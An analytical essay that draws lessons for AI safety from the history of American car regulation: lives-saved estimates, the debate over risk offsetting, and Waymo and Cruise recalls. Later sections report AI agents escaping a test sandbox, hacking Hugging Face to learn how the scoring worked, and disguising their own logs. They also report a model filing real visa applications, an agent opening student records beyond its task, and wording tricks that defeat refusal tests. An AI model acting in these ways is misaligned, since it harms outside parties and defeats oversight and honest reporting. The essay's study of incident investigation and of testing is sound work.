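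NHTSA's statisticians drew on earlier studies that compared cars built just before and just after a maker introduced a feature. They estimated that energy-absorbing steering columns prevent 12.1 per cent of driver deaths in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 equipment, so 1,000 such deaths would fall to 879. Three-point belts prevent 42 per cent of those, leaving 510, and airbags prevent 25.3 per cent of the remainder, leaving 381. The model runs this calculation in reverse. In this example, it would start from the 381 deaths that police recorded in modern cars, remove the airbags, belts and columns one at a time, and arrive at 1,000. The difference of 619 is the estimated number of lives saved.

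This method is more informative than fitting a trend line to death rates, because each step compares similar cars. But errors in the percentages compound. Jensen, a journalist who covers road safety, quotes NHTSA admitting that no database has enough information for an exact count.

In a January 2015 report, NHTSA used the same method to separate the effect of safer vehicles from that of everything else. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent from 1960 to 2012. NHTSA estimated that safer vehicles alone would have cut the risk to 44 per cent of its 1960 level, and that everything else alone would have cut it to 43 per cent. Multiplying the two gives the 19 per cent that remained. On this estimate, vehicle technology and all other causes contributed about equally.

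Changes to cars and changes outside them made driving safer at different times. Between 1965 and 1975 most of the gain came from outside the car, as the large generation born after the war grew out of its most dangerous driving years and the country completed many of its motorways. From 1983 to 2012 the risk due to the vehicle halved, while the combined effect of everything else improved only slightly. Other safety work continued in that period, but other changes partly offset its gains. The share of deaths that involved drunk drivers fell from over 40 per cent in 1984 to 31 per cent in 2012, and ambulance and hospital care improved, but there were also more elderly drivers, and more people moved to outlying suburbs, where cars go faster. NHTSA did not separately estimate the effects of roads, medicine or drunk driving.

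Engineering also doesn't account for all the gains attributed to vehicles. NHTSA counts the rise in seat belt use as a benefit of vehicle technology, but that rise required state laws and police enforcement.

Estimates differ on how much credit the federal standards deserve. Simons and colleagues attribute 64 per cent of the 860,000 lives saved to the standards and the rest to features that makers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all of them. The 64 per cent figure may be too low, because makers sometimes fit a device early when they expect a rule, or too high, because they might eventually have fitted some compulsory devices anyway.

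The injury researcher Leon Robertson gives a much higher figure than NHTSA. He estimates that all federal and state safety policies together prevented 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015 (Jensen 2018, *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*). This implies that without them hundreds of thousands of Americans would have died on the roads each year in recent times. NHTSA's number is safer to use, because Robertson's covers far more than vehicle design and requires a guess about how people would have behaved for half a century with no safety policy.

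The California report on frontier AI said that safety had not made cars unaffordable, but it gave no figures. Simons and colleagues estimate that the features associated with the standards cost $38 billion in 2019, including the extra fuel needed to carry their weight. Americans bought about 17 million cars and light trucks that year, so this comes to a little over $2,000 per new vehicle. The direct economic savings, such as avoided medical costs and lost work, were five times as large.

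### Whether drivers used up the gain

The lives-saved model starts from crashes that happened. If seat belts make some drivers feel safe enough to speed, they would cause some of those crashes, and the model would count people who survived them as lives saved.

The economist Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago made this objection famous in 1975. He reasoned that drivers trade safety against getting somewhere sooner, so a device that makes crashes less deadly leads people to drive faster. If a belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but drivers respond by having twice as many crashes, then as many drivers die as before, and pedestrians, who have no belt, die twice as often.

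Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the regulations and used it to predict what would have happened without them. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher, but he found no such difference. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians were killed and there were more non-fatal crashes. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying that the result he was most confident in was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

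If Peltzman was right, the second premise of the argument from cars fails. But his data ended in 1972, when most cars on the road were older than the standards and few people wore belts. Kahane later estimated that vehicle technology saved only about 5 per cent of the people in cars who would otherwise have died that year. National figures also respond to the economy and the number of teenage drivers, so an effect that small is easy to miss even if no one drives faster. The reported rise in pedestrian deaths is harder to dismiss, because a weak effect on occupants would not produce it.

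Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed that part of the result, arguing that Peltzman had lumped together groups that regulation affected differently, such as pedestrians and motorcyclists. After correcting for this, he found that regulation had reduced deaths and left pedestrian deaths unchanged. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found that the laws had saved many lives, with little or no sign of riskier driving.

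Other economists found that Peltzman was right about offsetting but overestimated it. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, were closer to Peltzman's view. They judged the offset large enough to matter and expected compulsory restraints to have only a modest net effect, though they could not measure it precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, noted that most tests had found some offsetting but had used national or state totals, which cannot show how individual drivers respond. Their own study of individual drivers suggested that riskier driving cancelled the benefit of airbags.

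Seat belt laws offer a better test because states passed them in different years, so researchers can compare states. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed, and found no significant support for offsetting. One likely reason for the smaller reduction is that careful people, who seldom crash, buckle up first. A reassessment by Anderson and colleagues (2023), with data up to 2019, reached a similar result. According to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the reassessment links laws that let police stop a car solely for an unworn belt to 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among occupants.

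The clearest result comes from the most recent technology, driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking. Maheshri and colleagues studied crashes in Texas from 2010 to 2018, comparing versions of the same model with and without these systems. They found nearly two thirds fewer fatal crashes in the versions that offered them. This figure includes the effect of any change in how people drove, but it measures the systems' effect only if safer drivers were not more likely to choose the better-equipped versions. Carmakers had introduced the systems without being legally required to.

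The studies support the idea that drivers offset some of the benefit of safety devices by taking more risks, though the amount varies with the device and is rarely the whole benefit. Peltzman does not object to seat belts. In an interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that he set out to find the benefit of the regulation and turned to drivers' behaviour only when his assistant could not find any. The same effect is worth watching for in AI, because a company that trusts its filters may release a more capable model sooner and so lose some of the safety it gained.

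### People outside the car

Almost all the lives saved in the official estimate were those of people inside vehicles. Kahane credits vehicle technology with saving 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, of whom only 2,935, less than half of one per cent, were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Belts and airbags don't protect the people a car hits, but better brakes or steering saved some of them by preventing collisions.

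The gap has widened since 2009. About 4,100 pedestrians died on American roads that year. The number passed 7,500 in 2022, and Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) still puts it at more than 7,000 a year. Pedestrians' share of road deaths rose from about one in eight to more than one in six. Cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025, even as the overall death rate came close to its record low, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026).

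Peltzman's theory is a poor explanation of this rise, even though it predicts harm to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths fell in most other rich countries during the 2010s, although drivers there had the same belts and airbags. Researchers have instead studied conditions more particular to the United States, such as tall, heavy pickup trucks and SUVs and wide, fast roads through built-up areas. They disagree on how much each contributes.

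Pedestrian safety has been neglected partly for commercial reasons. Buyers have good reason to pay for an airbag that may save their own lives, and much less reason to pay for a softer bonnet that may save a stranger's. Several other countries have made pedestrian protection compulsory, while American standards concentrated on occupants. This matters for the comparison with AI because the victims of misuse are usually outsiders. An AI company's customers will pay for accurate and private answers, but someone whom a criminal defrauds with the model's help has no such influence. The history of cars therefore gives good reason to expect safeguards that protect AI users, and weaker reason to expect safeguards that protect other people.

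### What the delay cost

Almost 1.2 million people died on American roads between the start of 1960, a few months after Volvo introduced its seat belt, and the end of 1984, the year of the first state belt law. Most would have died even if everyone had worn a belt, because belts don't save the wearer in many crashes and don't protect pedestrians.

Kahane's yearly figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths could have been avoided. From 1975 to 1984, vehicle technology saved about 11 per cent of the people in cars and light trucks who would otherwise have died. By 1988, with belt laws in many states, it saved about 25 per cent. If the 1988 share had applied from 1975 to 1984, about 50,000 more people would have lived. Some of the difference is due to newer equipment in 1988 cars, which makes this estimate too high. But many people still did not wear belts in 1988, so stricter enforcement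 could have saved more.

Carmakers share the responsibility for this with drivers and politicians. Carmakers fought the airbag for two decades, but the public resented the seat-belt interlock and Congress abolished it. State governments could have required people to wear seat belts at any time after 1968. The Australian state of Victoria did so in 1970, fourteen years before New York.

Other countries also did better overall than the United States. Science Serving Society, a website on traffic research, reports that deaths per distance travelled fell by between 4 and 10 per cent a year in twelve industrialised countries from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. In a comparison of deaths per vehicle on the same website, the United States dropped from first place to sixteenth. If the American rate had fallen as fast as Canada's, there would have been 13,718 fewer deaths a year by the end of the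 period compared, and if it had fallen as fast as Australia's, 20,429 fewer. Countries differ in roads, cities and drinking habits, so better policy might not have closed the whole gap. But Canadians and Australians kept buying and driving cars throughout, so many of the extra American deaths resulted from slow safeguards and could have been prevented without giving up cars.

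## How far AI can be made safer by learning from failures

The second condition is that people see AI's failures and learn from them. With cars, engineers and officials did this through iterative safety improvement. In each round, they fixed problems that had shown up in use. A full round has seven steps, and the early airbags that killed people went through all of them.

| Step | What happened with early airbags |
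|---|---|
| Failure | Airbags killed children and small adults in minor crashes |
| Record | Police reports and a national file of fatal crashes brought the deaths to officials' attention |
| Investigation | Government teams examined the cars and the injuries, crash by crash |
| Cause | The victims had been very close to the bag as it inflated, often because they wore no belt or sat in a rear-facing child seat |
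| Fix | Makers fitted weaker bags from about the 1998 model year |
| Standard | A federal rule of 2000 required airbags that adapt to the person in the seat or switch off |
| Check | Officials went on counting and found that such deaths had become rare |

Learning from failures stops if any step fails. If nobody records the deaths, nobody looks for their cause, and a useless fix can stay in place for years if nobody checks it. People also keep getting hurt during the process, so the method suits failures that a society can withstand several times.

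### Driverless cars inside the car-safety system

A driverless car is an AI system that comes under the same regulator, NHTSA, as any other car, and the same recall law, which requires makers to repair, replace or take back products with safety defects. This makes driverless cars the closest test of whether learning from failures works for AI. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required their operators to report crashes, including minor ones.

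By the end of June 2026, the driverless taxis that Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs in several American cities had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than the company would expect from human drivers over that distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. They also had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, whom seat belts and airbags do not protect.

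Waymo's researchers base their estimate of what human drivers would have done on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. They weight these figures towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. They also raise the human injury rate, because the police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes. They do not make this correction for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

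These are the company's own figures, but they rest on crash reports that the law requires and that outsiders can download. The research has passed peer review, though analysts point out that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably. At the national average, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a firm comparison. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would come closer to Waymo's record.

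Waymo's school bus recall shows how learning from failures works in practice. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged it likely that the same thing had happened before. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars stopping for a bus, then setting off again before it had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Every affected car already had new software by the time of the recall.

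The new software did not end the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it. In Austin, the school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off while a pupil was crossing. A quick update may not fix a fault, and NHTSA learned of the continuing violations because someone kept counting them after the update.

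The same system allows partial withdrawals. During a 2026 recall over closed construction zones on freeways, NHTSA recorded that Waymo was restricting freeway driving while its engineers developed a fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, some of which had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled.

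A regulator can also take one company's driverless cars off the road. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her several metres as it pulled over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect and no end date. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among its grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In its suspension order, the DMV wrote that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre when they met the day after the crash.

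Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Waymo's cars kept driving throughout, so the industry was far from halted. But the case also shows how much the record of a failure depends on the company's honesty. Cruise could not hide the omission for long, partly because the crash had injured a woman on a city street in front of witnesses.

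### Why failures on the road teach cheaply

A driverless car can hurt only the people in it or near it. A software fault may be present in the whole fleet, but it causes separate crashes spread over time. If a fault injures someone once every ten million miles and the fleet drives two million miles a week, the first injury comes after about five weeks and the tenth after almost a year. Waymo owns its cars, so it can change or park them all after the first injury or two.

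Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who study technology policy, still think the authorities have been too cautious. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, they criticize Congress for failing in 2017 to pass two bills that would have set national rules for driverless cars. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have saved all of them, but describe an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because a safer technology arrives late. They want Congress to stop the states from regulating the development of AI models, so that AI is not delayed in the same way.

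The 278,000 deaths are a poor measure of the harm done by the delay. No company offered the public rides without a safety driver at scale in 2018, and even Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, so a law passed in 2017 could have prevented only a small share of those deaths. The argument against delay is stronger for the future. If Waymo's results hold as the fleet grows, each year of unnecessary delay will lead to many avoidable deaths. But this argument relies on a measured benefit and on failures that stay small. An AI model that helps to discover medicines may also save lives, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how many lives each released model saves, or a comparable limit on the damage one could do.

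Public attention also affects which failures people learn from. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes how Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing. On an average day about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, and few of those deaths make the news. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, considers this a double standard that slows a life-saving technology. He has a point, but learning from failures also depends on scrutiny of minor ones.

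### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

When a car injures a pedestrian, the police come, but an AI agent that enters a system it should not may leave only entries in a log, and the people who hold the log may not read them.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents in an environment that it believed was sealed off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the date of Hugging Face's announcement.

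| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages on an internal OpenAI service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down |
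| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to agents' activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts. When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. OpenAI's alert came six days after the break-in ended and was about something else.

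OpenAI had by then received about two months of warnings. Some of its staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp its significance, so the company failed to learn from what its staff had seen. It accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Outsiders found out quickly, eight days after the break-in ended, because the victim was outside the company. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the public might have learned nothing. California has since sued the company over the attack.

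Other developers then searched their own records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that came to light in October. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself.

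### Near misses and the missing count

The visa applications were a near miss, a failure that did no serious harm but could have in other circumstances. Near misses give organisations a chance to learn without serious harm, but most organisations that use AI don't learn from them.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, Anna August (2026) describes a failure she found as an auditor of AI systems. A university used an agent to answer students' general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. August found that the agent had begun to open students' personal records, which it did not need, though it did nothing further with them. The university's engineers fixed the fault once they saw the access logs, but they kept no official record of it, because no rule required one and nobody had the job of tracking such events. Another university with the same product would therefore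 have had to discover the fault for itself. August writes that most organisations she audits have no such records either.

This is one auditor's experience. Her clients chose to be audited, so they may be more careful than average, in which case the overall situation is worse than what she saw.

The best-known public count of failures is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers compile largely from news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites its figure of 233 incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The increase may mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it, or that more journalists were looking for incidents. The database covers harms from systems in use and leaves out near misses and weaknesses caught in time. Its total is also tiny compared with the number of incidents companies record privately. August notes that by late September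 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of those were probably trivial, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

Road safety officials can divide deaths by miles driven. AI has no agreed equivalent of the vehicle mile, and companies do not publish complete usage figures, so nobody can calculate whether the rate of harm is rising or falling.

### From investigation to cause

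After the break-in, OpenAI invited outsiders to study how its agents had behaved. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

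A mistake in the test left many of these agents with tasks that had no solution, and they started looking for another way to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined in even when they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, citing the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods and the influence of messages from other agents, a combination it calls rare and unexpected.

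This is much more than the public usually learns about a failure inside an AI company. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text. METR states that, apart from the removals the text points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigation did not cover the warnings in May, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They admit that, while drafting, they were conscious that a harsh result might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again.

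In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence about a crash by law and publish its conclusions without the manufacturer's permission. METR has asked for something closer to this for AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. That could take weeks or months. The cause may be harder to identify than a rigid steering column, which an engineer can measure, because it may be spread over months of training that nobody fully understands.

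The cause may also lie outside the model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, take this lesson from Ralph Nader, whose book title they adapt (the AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). Nader treated safety as a responsibility shared by many parts of society, while carmakers blamed the driver. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat safety as a property of the model that a good score can establish. In their view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the staff, their incentives and the rules they work under. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

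One of the school-bus violations in Austin fits this account. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Software that rejected the wrong answer might have prevented the violation, but so might better training or a clearer camera image for the assistant. Measuring only the car's vision would have missed the problem.

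Kroll and colleagues also argue that organisations usually know of the danger before a disaster. Some engineers at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger could fail in the cold, but this knowledge did not reach the people deciding on the launch in a form that stopped it. The break-in at Hugging Face followed the same pattern, since OpenAI's staff had seen the message board and let the test go on.

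They go too far in dismissing questions about risk "from AI" itself as a distraction from real systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found new flaws in software and organised hundreds of participants without a human plan. Those abilities belong to the models, and even a well-run company would have to contain them. But they are right on their main point, that retraining the models would not by itself repair a process in which staff saw an alarm and carried on.

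### Fixes with a measured effect

Some fixes have clearly improved deployed models. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Two months later OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it had changed the model with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. It estimated that unsatisfactory answers in such conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, satisfactory answers rose from 77 to 91 per cent.

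This case has most of the loop: a death, a public record, a change to the product and a measurement. But OpenAI decided what counted as satisfactory and did the measuring. The result is also more like a crash-test score than a count of lives saved, because it measures the model's answers, not what happened to users afterwards.

After the break-in, OpenAI developed a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it. The instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use can reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. That figure compares results on the same test with and without these safeguards, and the test may not predict behaviour in live use. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave some attacks when many agents are running. If one agent in ten would otherwise attack, one in a thousand still would, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in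 the experiments that led to the break-in.

Anthropic tried to act before a failure occurred. In April 2026, because of the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, it limited access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

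This sequence supports the case for adding safeguards without halting development. A company held back a dangerous product, gave defenders a head start of about two months, and then sold a version with safeguards, which shows that staged release is commercially possible. The sequence does not show how much harm the safeguards prevented, because that would require knowing what attackers tried and failed to do.

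Such safeguards can also get in the way of defenders, whereas seat belts do not stop ambulance crews from reaching patients. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. Its staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

### Standards, and somebody to check them

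The last two steps of the loop are the weakest for frontier models. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process for doing so. Hoefer reports that three federal agencies then published practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models. Those practices are voluntary. In the European Union, August explains, the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, and it would not cover near misses.

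August proposes three measures, none of which would require a slowdown. Governments would require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline and let independent auditors examine their testing environments as well as their products. As an auditor, she has a professional interest in compulsory audits. But audits of testing would address a gap, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, and the model that did most of the damage was not intended for release.

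Matias and Zhang point to failures that these measures could still miss. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments. In June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone runs such a model on their own computer, its developer has no logs from which to report failures. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting that does not rely on the large developers.

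No American safety agency currently has the kind of power over AI models that let NHTSA reopen Waymo's school-bus recall. OpenAI has published a plan to improve its security, monitoring, training and incident response, but OpenAI itself will largely judge whether the plan works.

### Whether AI will leave time to learn

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think society will have time to build what is missing. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be sudden, from the development of useful products and their adoption. They argue that adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because users and regulators want proof. They mention a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in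 its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Similarly, driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on the road had to be safe enough to allow the next.

For catastrophic risks, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance with better computer security. It opposes drastic measures based on the idea that AI will escape control, on the grounds that they would do damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The paper acknowledges uncertainty and describes normal AI as the median outcome, so its argument leaves room for worse ones.

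Hugging Face's response is a good example of resilience. The company detected the attackers itself, closed the flaws they had used and rebuilt the affected machines, all within days. It found no sign that they had tampered with the public models that other developers download.

Other events of 2026 fit the theory less well. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the break-in happened during development, before any customer had chosen to adopt the model responsible for most of it. Adoption is also not always slow where the stakes are high. Hayes (2026), in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, relays a CNN report that a US intelligence analyst used an AI tool to assess a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The tool wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst believed it and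 used AI to write a convincing report. American planes took off, but no attack followed. The public learned of this from journalists months later. A failure of this kind could start a war the first time it goes uncorrected, leaving little opportunity to apply its lessons.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal view by one of the attack's investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". A single incident cannot establish that, and the visa applications came to light afterwards. But METR found a reason to worry about future warnings. The agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and they disguised some of what they did in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. Crash investigators have had to deal with dishonest companies, but never with a car that tampers with the evidence. The agents'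 alterations were small, and the attack's investigators caught them.

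## Crash tests, AI tests and the problem of adversaries

When engineers learn from failures in use, people often get hurt before the product improves. A good test before release can prevent those injuries if the product later behaves as it did in the test. The third condition is that tests and safeguards hold up in use, including against people who try to defeat them.

### What a passed crash test shows

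In a frontal crash test, engineers run a car into a barrier at a set speed with instrumented dummies in the seats. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) uses 40 miles an hour. Engineers use the result from one car to draw conclusions about thousands of crashes they have not tested.

Physics lets them do this. A car of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*², which its structure has to absorb in a crash. At 30 miles an hour the car has (30/40)², or 56 per cent, of the energy it has at 40, so if the cabin kept its shape at 40, engineers have good reason to expect it to do so at 30. They also know which properties matter, so they may need to retest a car with a heavier engine but not one that has only changed colour.

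The inference covers only milder crashes of the same kind, and even there it has exceptions. For example, some early airbags killed children in minor crashes, because the dangerous force came from the bag and not the collision. A good result also may not carry over to a crash with a different geometry. For years most models did well in the institute's moderate overlap test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits the barrier. In 2012 the institute added a small overlap test, in which only 25 per cent does, as when the corner of a car hits a tree. This kind of impact bypasses the car's main front structure. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that only about 10 per cent of vehicles earned a good rating when the programme began, and 40 per cent got a poor one.

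### Why a benchmark score covers less

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that AI has no equivalent of this physics. Regulators increasingly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and hope that a good score will work like a passed crash test. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, whatever color it is painted. Nobody can make a similar prediction about a language model, because nobody knows which features of a request determine the answer. Even punctuation can affect whether a model refuses.

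Stanovsky and colleagues measured how much such details matter. They started from AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests on which a model scores well by refusing. They took ten test cases from each of 16 categories, such as self-harm and illegal drugs, and produced 20 wordings of each of the 160 cases. The wordings differed in formatting or in the introductory sentence, but the meaning of the request stayed the same. Eleven models produced 35,200 responses in total, and another model judged whether each was a refusal.

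For most of the models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best wording and the worst, and for Mixtral 8x7B it differed by as much as 20. Some models refused a request in one format and answered it in another.

Five percentage points on 160 cases is only eight answers, and a model's answers vary by chance. Stanovsky and colleagues checked for this by comparing wordings two at a time. A median of 11 of the 45 pairs differed by more than chance would explain, so the effect is real but modest for most models. The models were also small, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and far less capable than the frontier models of late 2026.

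The evidence on current models looks better. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1, describing the model's abilities and test results. It reported no critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards). The tradeoff was that the safeguards blocked some harmless uses. Anthropic looked for ways past the safeguards rather than repeating the rewording experiment, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But changing the capitalization of a prompt is unlikely to get the most dangerous help from a leading model today.

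Tests can provide evidence of safety even without a theory of how a system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and Waymo's safety record comes from counting crashes over millions of miles. If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen real user requests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below one in a thousand, because a model that failed at that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of such a run.

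Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, recommend evidence of this sort for AI in cars. They want developers to test in simulation, move gradually to real roads, and keep checking that the conditions there match the ones the system learned from. They don't expect formal proofs of safety for such complex systems. They also point out that further training changes a model's weights, which makes earlier validation obsolete. A developer therefore has to repeat its tests each time it releases an improved version.

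Statistical evidence is reliable only while the requests in the test resemble the requests in use. They no longer do when an attacker sends the one wording in a thousand that gets past the model's safeguards. Test results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Carmakers who designed for the test

Car tests misled people when makers designed for them, even though the physics was known. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response to the small overlap test, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. But the institute tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger.

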